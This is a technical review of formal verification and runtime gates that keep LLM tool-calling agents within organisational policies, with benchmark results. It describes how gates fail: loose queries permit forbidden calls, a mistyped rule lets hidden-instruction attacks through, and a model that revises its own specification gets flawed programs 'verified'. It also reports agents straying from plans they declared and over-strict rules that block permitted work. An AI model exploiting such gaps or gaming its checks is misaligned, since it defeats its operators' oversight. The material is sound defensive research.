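CHECK_RULES   if hours <= 24                           -> CANCEL
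              otherwise                                -> REFUSE
CANCEL        cancel_reservation(id)                   -> DONE
```

The names in capitals are states, which are stages of the procedure. Each arrow is a transition to another state and involves at most one tool call. A condition on a transition, such as "hours <= 24", is a guard, and He and colleagues call the whole structure a guarded transition system. The plan ends at DONE or REFUSE.

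The variables "resv" and "hours" stand for results that don't exist yet. The plan still shows that the hours come from the booking time in the reservation record, not from something the customer typed.

### Carrying facts from state to state

Before the agent starts, nobody knows how old the booking is. Soteria therefore works out what must be true whenever the agent reaches a given state, whatever the tools return. Some of these facts come from the guards, and the rest come from tool contracts, which formally state what each tool requires of its inputs (the precondition) and guarantees about its result (the postcondition).

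Let *F*(*s*) be the facts at state *s*. If a transition with guard *g* leads from *s* to *s*′, it contributes

*F*(*s*) ∧ *g* ∧ (what the tool's postcondition adds)

to the facts at *s*′. For the cancellation plan, this gives:

| State | What must be true on arrival |
|---|---|
| CHECK_AGE | "resv" is the record of this reservation |
| CHECK_RULES | The same, and "hours" is the age of the booking |
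| CANCEL | The same, and hours ≤ 24 |
| REFUSE | The same, and hours > 24 |

When several transitions lead to one state, Soteria joins their facts with "or". For example, the airline's full policy also lets some insured passengers cancel later. If both routes led to CANCEL, the only fact guaranteed in that state would be that the booking is recent or the passenger is insured.

### Three checks on every plan

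Soteria turns the plan into formulas for Dafny, a program verifier that uses the solver Z3.

The first check is that every tool call meets the tool's precondition *P*:

*F*(*s*) ∧ *g* → *P*.

This has the same form as Zelkova's comparison of two policies, *X* → *Y*. Here *X* is the facts and the guard instead of the policy under test, and *Y* is the precondition instead of the boundary policy. Suppose the refund tool requires a positive amount, and a plan refunds the ticket price whenever the price is at least 0. The solver searches for a violation, price ≥ 0 ∧ ¬(price > 0), and finds one at a price of 0, which is a free ticket. If the model changes the guard to "price > 0", no violation exists and the call passes.

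The second check is that the agent can't get stuck. At every state where the plan branches, at least one guard must be true:

*F*(*s*) → (*g*₁ ∨ *g*₂ ∨ …).

A plan with the guards "hours < 24" and "hours > 24" would fail because it has no branch for a booking that is exactly 24 hours old. Soteria also rejects a plan if it has an intermediate state that no execution could reach.

The third check is that the plan obeys the organization's rules on every path. Many of these are sequence rules, so the proof needs a history of the calls. He and colleagues add some bookkeeping that exists only inside the proof: a step counter, a log of the calls to each tool, and a record of which tools' results each variable depends on. The flown-check rule becomes a formula about two of the logs:

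∀*c* ∈ cancellations ∃*k* ∈ flown checks: step(*k*) < step(*c*) ∧ id(*k*) = id(*c*) ∧ result(*k*) = "none flown".

A plan may cancel a reservation only after checking that same reservation and finding that none of its flights have been flown. The formula expressing this rule must hold at every point where the plan can end, including a refusal.

The refund rule uses the record of dependencies. An amount taken from the reservation record passes, and a figure that the customer typed fails. But the formula is looser than the rule, because twice the ticket price also depends on the reservation record and therefore passes. The dependency record also shows only which tool a value came from, not which call, so a plan that looks up two reservations could refund one at the price of the other.

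### The missing check and its repair

The cancellation plan tests the 24-hour rule but never checks for flown flights. When it reaches DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown checks is empty. The formula requires an earlier entry in the log of flown checks, so it is false. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs.

The formula is true on the path to REFUSE because there is no cancellation for it to apply to. A trial run with a 30-hour-old booking would therefore look fine. A run with a new booking whose passenger has not flown any of it would also look fine if the tester looked only at the result.

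Models often leave out steps. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 285 tasks governed by written procedures and checked their tool calls. Of the 10,895 checks that failed, 76% failed because the agent never made a required call, or never made a call that had to come before or after another one.

Soteria sends the failed rule back to the model, which has eight retries to correct the plan. The repaired plan has a new state and a stricter guard:

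```
LOOKUP        resv = get_reservation(id)               -> CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN   unflown = no_flights_flown(id)           -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hours = hours_between(resv.booked, now)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if unflown and hours <= 24               -> CANCEL
              otherwise                                -> REFUSE
CANCEL        cancel_reservation(id)                   -> DONE
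```

Both changes are necessary. If the plan included the check but didn't use the result, the solver could set that result to "false" and the formula would still fail. With the new guard, the agent can reach CANCEL only after a check that found no flown flights, so the proof covers every reservation and every booking time.

The model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer plan, so He and colleagues give it a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once. A larger plan can call a sub-plan like a tool, and the larger plan's proof relies only on the sub-plan's contract, for example that the reservation ends up either cancelled or unchanged. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If a plan still fails, Soteria uses the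 version with the fewest problems and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove the plan follows.

Some steps need judgement, such as choosing a suitable flight. A plan can leave these to the language model if it includes a condition on the answer, such as "every chosen flight has enough seats". The proof assumes the condition, and Soteria tests it when the model answers. Plans can't loop back to an earlier state, because the proof has to work through the states in order.

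### Getting the agent to follow the plan

Terraform carries out a saved plan exactly, but a language model receives its plan as text and may do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models by having them write plans and then carry them out. A run counted as faithful if the agent completed all the planned steps in order, with any number of extra actions in between. On three benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, 42% to 68% were.

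Agents followed long plans least often. On Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Qwen3.6-35B followed 62% of its shortest plans but 4% of those with more than ten steps. An agent may have good reason to depart from its plan, since it learns things along the way, but a proof about the plan doesn't cover what the agent does after that.

Oota and colleagues also tested software that controls the order of steps itself. The success rate on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, rose from 48% to 92%. However, the approach that worked best there carries out several plans and keeps the best result, which an airline can't do with cancellations.

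Soteria can bind an agent to its plan in two ways. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan's current state allows. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent looks up a reservation and immediately tries to cancel it. Soteria blocks the call, because the only call allowed then is the check for whether the flight has been flown. The agent makes the check, finds that the booking is 12 hours old, and cancels. Strict mode also blocks harmless calls. If the customer asks about a second reservation along the way, the agent can't look it up, because the plan has no such step.

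In the other mode, the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, but it may call any tool. A monitor checks each call against the rules and the log of earlier calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule. This check only evaluates the rules, so it needs no solver. The benchmark results come from this mode.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and a terminal. They wrote 24 formulas for the airline tasks, 33 for the retail tasks and 41 for Toolathlon, which took a few hours per benchmark. They compared Soteria with four alternatives: putting the rules only in the instructions, having a second language model judge each call, and using either of two monitors that check calls against formal rules but have no plan.

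The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a formula, first with the best alternative to Soteria for each model and then with Soteria. The costs are first for agents given the rules only in their instructions, and then for agents using Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon | Cost per airline task | Cost per Toolathlon task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% | $0.03 → $0.13 | $0.05 → $0.03 |
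| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% | $0.02 → $0.13 | $0.21 → $0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% | $0.08 → $0.13 | $0.34 → $0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 47% → 90% | 12% → 19% | $0.32 → $0.80 | $0.97 → $0.43 |

Soteria performed best for every model on every benchmark. It costs more on the airline and retail tasks because the model writes a new plan whenever the customer replies. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and the agent then wastes fewer steps.

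Much of the improvement probably comes from having a plan, rather than from proving it compliant. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it always made the change.

He et al. conclude that agents don't have to trade usefulness for safety, but their Toolathlon results are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the Toolathlon tasks with no safeguard and 19% with Soteria, counting tasks completed with violations. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 16% to 9%. Many of the Toolathlon rules require good habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file, so some of the tasks lost with Soteria may have been finished correctly and harmlessly without it.

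Soteria's gain over a monitor without a plan is also uncertain for the smallest model. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the two monitors, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### How little verification did alone

To measure what each part contributes, He and colleagues started with an unverified plan and added one part at a time. These are the results for the 50 airline tasks:

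| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Completed without a violation, GPT-5.4-mini | Completed without a violation, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| + verification | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| + sub-plans | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| + runtime monitor | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Verification cut violations only from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24. Having a plan at all reduced them more for GPT-5.4-mini, which committed 29 violations when it had the rules in its instructions but no plan.

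With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, but the agent still broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks. Some of these violations may come from plans that failed verification, but most must have occurred because the agent departed from a plan that Soteria had proved compliant. Adding the monitor eliminated all the remaining violations.

He and colleagues never ran the monitor with an unverified plan in this experiment, so the results don't show how much verification adds once a monitor is in place. Perhaps the monitor would do almost as well with an unverified plan as with a verified one.

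As with LeanGuard and Agent-C, the 100% conformance follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the score counts. If a formula is wrong, the agent can break the airline's policy and still score 100%. For example, the policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. With *n* for the number of passengers, the formula for the amount is

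amount = 100 × *n* ∨ amount = 50 × *n*.

Another formula requires the agent to confirm that the flight was cancelled or delayed, but neither formula ties the amount paid to which of the two happened. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay, twice what the policy allows, and still conform fully to the formulas. He and colleagues did find and correct some faulty formulas while auditing their results.

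### What a gate can't do

Checking a plan in advance is most useful for rules that require a later step. One Toolathlon rule requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can detect a missing read only when the agent finishes. Soteria can reject a plan before it starts if any path through it writes a file and ends without reading it back. The monitor checks again at the end, in case the agent did not follow the plan.

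A plan also helps after a blocked call. With a gate alone, the agent has to work out what to do instead. Soteria's flowchart shows which steps remain and under what conditions. If the monitor blocks a cancellation because the agent skipped checking whether the flight had already been flown, the agent can find the missing step in the flowchart.

But a compliant plan isn't necessarily a good one. A plan that immediately refuses every request breaks no rule. Under a plan that passes all three checks, the agent could still book the customer's replacement flight, find that the old reservation is too old to cancel, and stop at REFUSE, leaving the customer with two bookings. To prevent this, the airline would need another rule that before booking the new flight, the agent must confirm that the old reservation can be cancelled.

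### What the proof takes on trust

Soteria's proofs assume that the tool contracts are accurate. If the tool that checks for flown flights reads an outdated record, a plan with a valid proof can still cancel a reservation that the passenger has partly used. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, because the proof then rests on a false assumption. This check catches a cancellation that leaves the reservation active, but it can't catch a false report that no flights have been flown, because that report looks the same as a true one.

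The proof also assumes that the time given to the plan is still accurate when the agent uses it. In He and colleagues' example, the current time is an input to the plan. If the agent pauses for two hours before it computes the booking's age, it still uses the old time and could allow a late cancellation. This matters little if the agent makes a new plan whenever the customer replies, but it could be a problem for an agent that works through a long queue of requests.

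Contracts are harder to justify when a language model carries out the step. *Lean4Agent* (2026) checks that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps established, but it assumes that the result of a model's step will satisfy the postcondition whenever the preconditions held at the start. That assumption is usually reasonable for a database query but may not be for a model's summary of a legal contract.

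### Plans in ordinary language

Soteria's model writes its plan directly in a formal language, so the verifier checks the same plan that the agent follows. Other researchers have let the model plan in English and then translated the plan, but the model can make another mistake in the translation.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had two language models translate English plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. Each translation has a graph of states, listing the facts that hold in each state, and a formula requiring that the plan eventually reach its goal. A model checker, a program that explores all the states of such a graph, then determines whether the plan is valid. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly.

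| Method | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, model checker decides | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 translates, model checker decides | 95.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o judges directly | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 judges directly | 99.6% | 0% |

The first column leaves out plans that got no verdict because their translation wasn't valid code. If those count as failures, GPT-5 with the model checker judged 89% of the plans correctly. Both models did better without formal verification, and GPT-5 took about a third of the time.

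The model checker is reliable, but it checks only the translation it receives, and some of GPT-5's translations passed even though they didn't fully match the original plan. A strong model rarely needs help on these short puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods would compare on plans too complicated for a model to judge directly. The experiment also tested only whether plans reach their goals, not whether they obey an organization's rules.

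In *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), the rules come from the user and need translating too. The user describes a task, such as planning a week of meetings and childcare. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts the rules, which the user reads in English and corrects. A model checker then tests the plan against the rules, and GPT-4 has up to three attempts to satisfy them. The user can set how strictly each rule applies, and a plan may break the less strict ones.

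Lee and colleagues tried this with 12 people. Participants rated the full system significantly higher than GPT-4 alone for the quality of its plans, its usefulness and their satisfaction, but not for ease of use. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't count how many rules the plans broke. A more informative result is that when participants used a version that didn't let them correct the rules, five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood them.

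Reading a rule back in English doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. In one of VeriPlan's examples, a robot must clean until it finishes or its battery is dead. The published formula has a stray "not", so the robot is allowed to stop whenever its battery is *not* dead.

According to He and colleagues, VeriPlan's plans are also sequences without branches. That suits a weekly schedule, but not a cancellation that depends on what the agent finds in the reservation record.

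### Every sequence of up to sixteen calls

Soteria examines the paths of one plan, while MANTRA's encoding covers every sequence of tool calls up to a fixed length, planned or not. Anand and colleagues use the encoding to find mistakes in a benchmark's checks, but it could also be used to answer questions about what an agent might do.

The encoding gives each step its own set of unknowns: which tool runs, with what arguments, and what is true before and after. The tools' preconditions and postconditions connect one step to the next. In an example about ordering office equipment, a worker may collect an item from the warehouse only after the agent has checked the inventory. For every step *i*, the encoding includes

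tool*ᵢ* = assign worker → (inventory checked)*ᵢ* ∧ (worker assigned)*ᵢ*₊₁.

Facts that a tool doesn't change carry over to the next step. Without that condition, the solver could mark an inventory check as done when no tool had performed it.

A language model had written checks for this task that required both calls but did not specify their order. Anand and colleagues had Z3 search for a sequence that passed the checks but violated a precondition. Z3 returned a sequence that assigned the worker first and checked the inventory afterwards. The model then added the missing rule about order. After several rounds of repairs, people inspected the results, and 285 of the 703 generated tasks remained.

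The same method could test a set of gate rules against the shop's $500 refund limit. If *m* is the amount of a refund, each refund changes the running total by

total*ᵢ*₊₁ = total*ᵢ* + *m*ᵢ.

A solver that searches for a sequence of calls totaling $500 or more would quickly find two $400 refunds, which a query about one call can't detect. The encoding can also represent calls that change permissions, which AWS's analyzer for multiple policies ignores when it checks a list of actions.

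The search stops at a fixed length, so it avoids the undecidable question of what an unlimited sequence of commands could do. Anand and colleagues chose a limit of 16 steps because most of their tasks need only a few, and because proving that no violation exists takes much longer as the limit rises. The search would miss any violation that takes more than 16 calls.

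## Turning written rules into formal ones

Most organizations' rules, including the airline's, are in English, and a solver can't use them until somebody turns them into formulas, a step called formalization. He et al. wrote Soteria's formulas themselves, which is manageable for a few dozen rules. A company with hundreds of pages of procedures would want a language model to do it, and AgentCore already accepts policies in English.

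Written rules are hard to formalize because people leave a lot unsaid. "A reservation can be cancelled within 24 hours of booking" doesn't contain the word "only", but a human agent understands that a later cancellation needs some other justification. A formula includes that restriction only if somebody writes it in.

### A permission that forbids nothing

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline policy from τ²-bench into formulas for the solver Z3:

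1. A language model wrote the formulas in one attempt. They contained syntax errors, undefined names and incomplete rules, and the researchers couldn't use them.
2. The model also received Z3's error messages and corrected its output. This gave 50 to 60 lines that ran, but many essential rules were missing.
3. Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service that formalizes documents, produced about 600 lines. A language model estimated that they covered about 95% of the policy.
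4. The researchers gave the AWS service extra instructions, then reviewed and corrected the result by hand.

The third version looked nearly complete, but it had a serious flaw. Let *h* be the hours since booking, and let *c* mean that the agent may cancel. Leaving aside the policy's other grounds for cancelling, the service had written

*h* ≤ 24 → *c*.

This formula permits early cancellations and implies nothing about late ones. The airline meant

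*h* ≤ 24 ↔ *c*,

which also makes *c* false after 24 hours.

The flaw mattered because of what the researchers' gate asks the solver. Before each call, the gate adds the known facts to the rules, adds the statement that the call is allowed, and has Z3 check whether everything can be true together. If it can, the call runs. For a booking that is 30 hours old, the formula is

(*h* ≤ 24 → *c*) ∧ *h* = 30 ∧ *c*.

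The condition *h* ≤ 24 is false, so the rule is satisfied whatever *c* is. Z3 sets *c* to true and reports "satisfiable", and the agent cancels the reservation. This query allows any call that the translated rules don't forbid, so any restriction missing from the translation is not enforced.

A stricter gate would add ¬*c* instead and allow the call only if the result is unsatisfiable, which means that the rules guarantee permission:

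| Query about the faulty rule | Booked 10 hours ago | Booked 30 hours ago |
|---|---|---|
| Can the call be allowed? | Yes, so it runs | Yes, so it runs |
| Must the call be allowed? | Yes, so it runs | No, so the gate blocks it |

The stricter query gives the right answer in both cases, even with the faulty rule. It works like default deny and has the same drawback. If a policy contains only prohibitions, nothing in it guarantees permission, so the gate would block every call until somebody wrote explicit permissions.

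Zelkova avoids the problem because its formula is true for exactly the requests that a policy allows, so the solver can't choose whether a request is allowed. Searching all requests for a violation, as Zelkova does, would also have exposed the airline's faulty rule, because

(*h* ≤ 24 → *c*) ∧ *c* ∧ *h* > 24

is satisfiable, for example with *h* = 25. But somebody would have had to supply the condition *h* > 24 as the violation, much as AWS's customers do with boundary policies, and that is the part of the rule that the translation had lost.

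The gate also depends on a language model while the agent works. GPT-4o reads the conversation and the proposed call to fill in the values that the rules need, such as the booking time, and it can get them wrong. If a value were missing, the solver could assign one that makes the call acceptable.

With the hand-corrected rules, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, but its overall success on the tasks rose slightly and became more consistent. Its score fell by 26% from pass^1 to pass^4 with the gate, compared with 40% without it.

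A gate that lets through so many invalid calls isn't much of a guarantee. Some of those calls may have broken no rule, though, because the researchers seem to have compared the agent's calls with the ones the benchmark expects, and a call can differ from those for other reasons. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers found some of the faulty rules by running the benchmark and then fixed them.

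### Does a claim follow from the policy?

AWS built Automated Reasoning checks to verify what a chatbot tells people about a policy, rather than which tools an agent calls. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the checks work. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the paper.

The service splits a document into passages, and a language model turns each one into variables and rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. To check a chatbot's answer, language models translate it into premises and a conclusion, and a solver checks these against the rules. A conclusion that must be true is "valid", one that can't be true is "invalid", and one that could be either is "satisfiable". Under the faulty 24-hour rule, the claim that a customer can cancel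 after 30 hours would be only "satisfiable", so a company that accepted only valid claims would reject it.

In the paper's example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks the chatbot whether that is enough, and it answers no. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% if they pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of credit. Anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee, and visitors pay a 10% tax on what they spend.

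| | Without credits | With $15 of credits |
|---|---|---|
| Fee after the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spent on credits and cash | $32.50 | $9 + $23.125 = $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The senior can just afford to enter by buying credits, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. The solver returns "satisfiable" and gives both cases. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old models, accepted the chatbot's answer.

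To catch translation mistakes, three language models translate each answer separately, and a solver tests whether their translations agree logically. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree. The researchers tested it on a set of questions and answers about written conditions:

| Method | Valid answers approved, of 1,131 | Other answers approved, of 558 | Approvals that were right |
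|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |

The paper reports "soundness" of 99.4% for the second method. This figure is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so it is weaker than logical soundness, which allows no exceptions. A checker that rejected every answer would score 100%. The service comes fairly close to that, approving only 15% of the valid answers. When it did approve an answer, it was right only slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved more than three times as many valid answers.

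Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also test for agreement. They formalize a rule, translate the formula back into English, formalize that English, and use a solver to compare the two formulas. They tried this on two Texas legal codes, including the state's traffic laws. Disagreement shows that some step went wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that every step went right, because if the first translation loses an exception, the English version and the second formula will probably lack it too.

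### A rule that locks everyone out

Some translation errors are easy to find without a solver. The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. A language model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. Two of those tools look up customers, and the agent has no other way to authenticate anyone, so enforcing the rule would have stopped every conversation at the first step.

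Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns written policies into rules for a gate and removes such defects. A rule names a condition, the tools it applies to, and whether the condition must be true or false for the calls to run. The language model can't invent conditions. It chooses from a fixed vocabulary, and a table lists which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition reads. For the authentication rule, the compiler computes

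tools to block = tools named by the model − tools that can satisfy the condition,

and the two lookup tools drop out. Similar checks remove rules that read an argument the tool doesn't have, rules that require authentication in a system with no way to authenticate, and demands for the customer's consent before the agent merely looks something up.

| Fate of the model's candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
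|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected because they could not work | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few runs produced them | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

The researchers ran the model five times on each policy, so most of the rejected candidates were duplicates. Of 79 airline candidates, 10 survived, as did 5 of 53 retail ones. The number of structural defects is a better measure of quality. 29 airline candidates and 7 retail ones had such a defect, counting those that the compiler could repair. In a separate run with all the checks switched off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3 could never work. The checks were still needed with a stronger model. One of its airline rules would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools because it required authentication, which they don't offer.

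A broken rule can also fail silently. In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, the compiler wrote a rule against messaging recipients the user hadn't named. The rule checked an argument called "recipient", which most of the relevant tools don't have, so it never blocked calls to those tools. On the benchmark's workplace chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. None succeeded after the compiler replaced the condition with one that the tools supported. But the agent then completed only 14% of its legitimate chat tasks, down from 57%, because those tasks often involve people, channels or links that the agent finds by reading.

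These checks can be so simple because Yu and colleagues had already done much of the formalization by writing the program for each condition in the vocabulary. The model chose a condition called "cancellation ineligible" and attached it to the cancellation tool, but it didn't have to express the 24-hour rule or the other grounds for cancelling. Winston and colleagues gave their model the harder job of expressing such conditions itself. The checks also examine one rule at a time, so two rules that each pass can still block each other's tools.

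Yu and colleagues measured violations independently by replaying the conversations through hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The agent was Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, a fairly small open-weight model.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, violations | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
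| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made far fewer changes with the gate but completed no fewer tasks. Many of the blocked changes would have left the database in the wrong state, so blocking them let the agent try again. Its probability of succeeding in all of four attempts at a task rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. The retail agent made about as many changes with the gate as without it, while violations fell sharply, so the gate didn't reduce violations there by stopping the agent from working. The small drop in completed retail tasks could be due to chance.

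### Eighty-eight medical rules

A long policy risks stopping an agent from working. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that read and update medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with help from GPT-5.2 and programmed safeguards for 23 of its rules by hand.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new rules in Cedar. Cedar's tools then checked the syntax, compared the rules with the schema, and looked for conflicting or pointless rules. A second language model judged whether the rules matched the policy's meaning. Claude Opus 4.7 copied further restrictions from the software in which the earlier team had built its safeguards.

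To test the result, they replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical record tasks. They report that Cedar blocked more runs than the hand-built rules had found unsafe, and they attribute this to better coverage of the policy. The picture changes when the count includes only the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record:

| Agent's tools | Ordinary tasks blocked | Attacks blocked |
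|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 of 89 (100%) | 34 of 34 |
| A specific tool for each operation | 79 of 84 (94.0%) | 33 of 33 |
| Specific tools with the 23 hand-built safeguards | 85 of 86 (98.8%) | 32 of 32 |

The gate blocked every attack that involved a write, but it also blocked nearly every ordinary task that involved one. A policy that forbade all writes would have scored at least as well on this test. Mondl and colleagues say they measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, not how useful the agent remains. They also warn that developers tend to switch off rules that are too strict.

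Many of the blocks may have been correct. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's approval before every write, and the two rules about this fired 416 times each, more than any others. In a live test, a blocked agent could have asked for approval and tried again, but a recording can't show whether it would have.

Other blocks came from conflicting rules. One of the copied restrictions blocks any service request (an order for something such as a test) whose stated priority is not "stat", the medical term for "immediately". A rule from the written policy blocks "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine request therefore passes both rules only if it states no priority. The copied rule fired 280 times.

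Cedar's general check for conflicts does not flag the problem, because an urgent request satisfies both rules. A solver could find it if someone used it to check whether the rules ever allow a request marked "routine". That is a lower limit of the kind GuardDuty checks, and each task the agents must be able to do would need one.

### When one model writes both the rule and its test

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025), researchers at IBM had language models write ordinary program code instead of logical formulas. A model finds the passages of the airline policy that apply to each tool and makes up examples of calls that obey or break them. These examples become tests, and a model writes a Python function for each rule and corrects it until it passes its tests. The function runs before the tool does and can look up data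 itself.

The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand, which the model never saw. When GPT-4.1 wrote functions from a correct list of the relevant passages, they passed 82% of these tests on average. They passed 75% when the list came from GPT-4o. That list contained 77% of the passages it should have, and GPT-4o's lists got worse when the policy document also contained irrelevant rules. The functions had passed tests made from the model's own reading of the policy, but those tests can't reveal a passage that the model overlooked.

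With these functions, the agent's success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and its chance of succeeding ten times in a row rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. But the researchers used only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. A function that refused too much would barely lower the success rate on those tasks. The other 28 tasks would have shown whether the agent still helped customers with permitted requests.

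*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), from Google, replaces some of the testing with proof. A language model writes a policy function together with a contract of preconditions and postconditions, and a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. As in Winston and colleagues' system, another model fills in the function's arguments while the agent works.

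VeriGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks from 51.9% to 0% on a benchmark of attacks on agents, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 42.1% to 63.3%. On two tests of access rules, its decisions were 100% correct on one and 95% to 97% correct on the other, depending on the model. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step was added. The proofs may prevent rarer mistakes, but these experiments don't show that they do.

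A proof shows only that the function matches its contract, and the same model wrote both from the same instruction. Suppose a company forbids email to outside addresses, and the model treats any address containing the company's name as internal. The function and the contract will both accept an address at "company.attacker.com", and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person checking the contract.

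*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) shows the risk of letting a model rewrite the rules until the check passes. In one of its comparisons, a language model wrote both the formal version of a program and its specification, and could revise both until the verifier Dafny accepted them. It produced proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the programs known to be wrong. This setup was deliberately careless and lacked the separate stages and frozen parts of the paper's own method.

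### What a solver can find on its own

Some defects are visible in the formal rules themselves, so a solver can look for them without any information about what the organization wanted. Let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be general rules, *P*₁ and *P*₂ two permits, and *F* the forbids taken together:

| Defect | The solver finds this unsatisfiable |
|---|---|
| Contradiction: the rules can't all be true | *R*₁ ∧ *R*₂ ∧ … |
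| Vacuity: permit *P*₁ never has any effect | *P*₁ ∧ ¬*F* |
| Redundancy: permit *P*₂ already covers everything in *P*₁ | *P*₁ ∧ ¬*P*₂ |

If the rules contradict each other, a gate that checks whether a call *can* be allowed blocks every call, because no statement is consistent with the rules. But a gate that checks whether a call *must* be allowed lets every call through, because contradictory rules imply every conclusion. AWS's service guards against this by checking whether the premises can all be true together before it calls any conclusion valid.

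But a set of rules can pass all three tests and still differ from the written policy. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of the field, calls checking a formula's meaning an open challenge and describes feedback from solvers as rigorous but partial.

### What needs a person or a record

One of Yu and colleagues' translations had the right condition but reversed its effect. A telecom company's policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule is consistent and can be obeyed, so no structural check detected the error.

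The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and counting how many of the agent's calls the new rules would have refused. The reversed rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, attached to the tool that restores a customer's phone line, refused none of 44 calls, so the researchers kept it there.

Replaying conversations works less well for catching a rule that is only slightly too broad. Under the airline policy, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but passengers can upgrade their cabin if the flights stay the same. The compiled rule blocked these upgrades too. Replay didn't flag the mistake because the researchers had set the threshold at 90% of a tool's calls being refused, and the rules refused 72% of flight changes, mostly because confirmations were missing. The researchers found the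 mistake after a second language model reviewed the refused calls and they checked its objections against the policy and the flight records. The hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so an independent checker can repeat a misreading that is easy to make.

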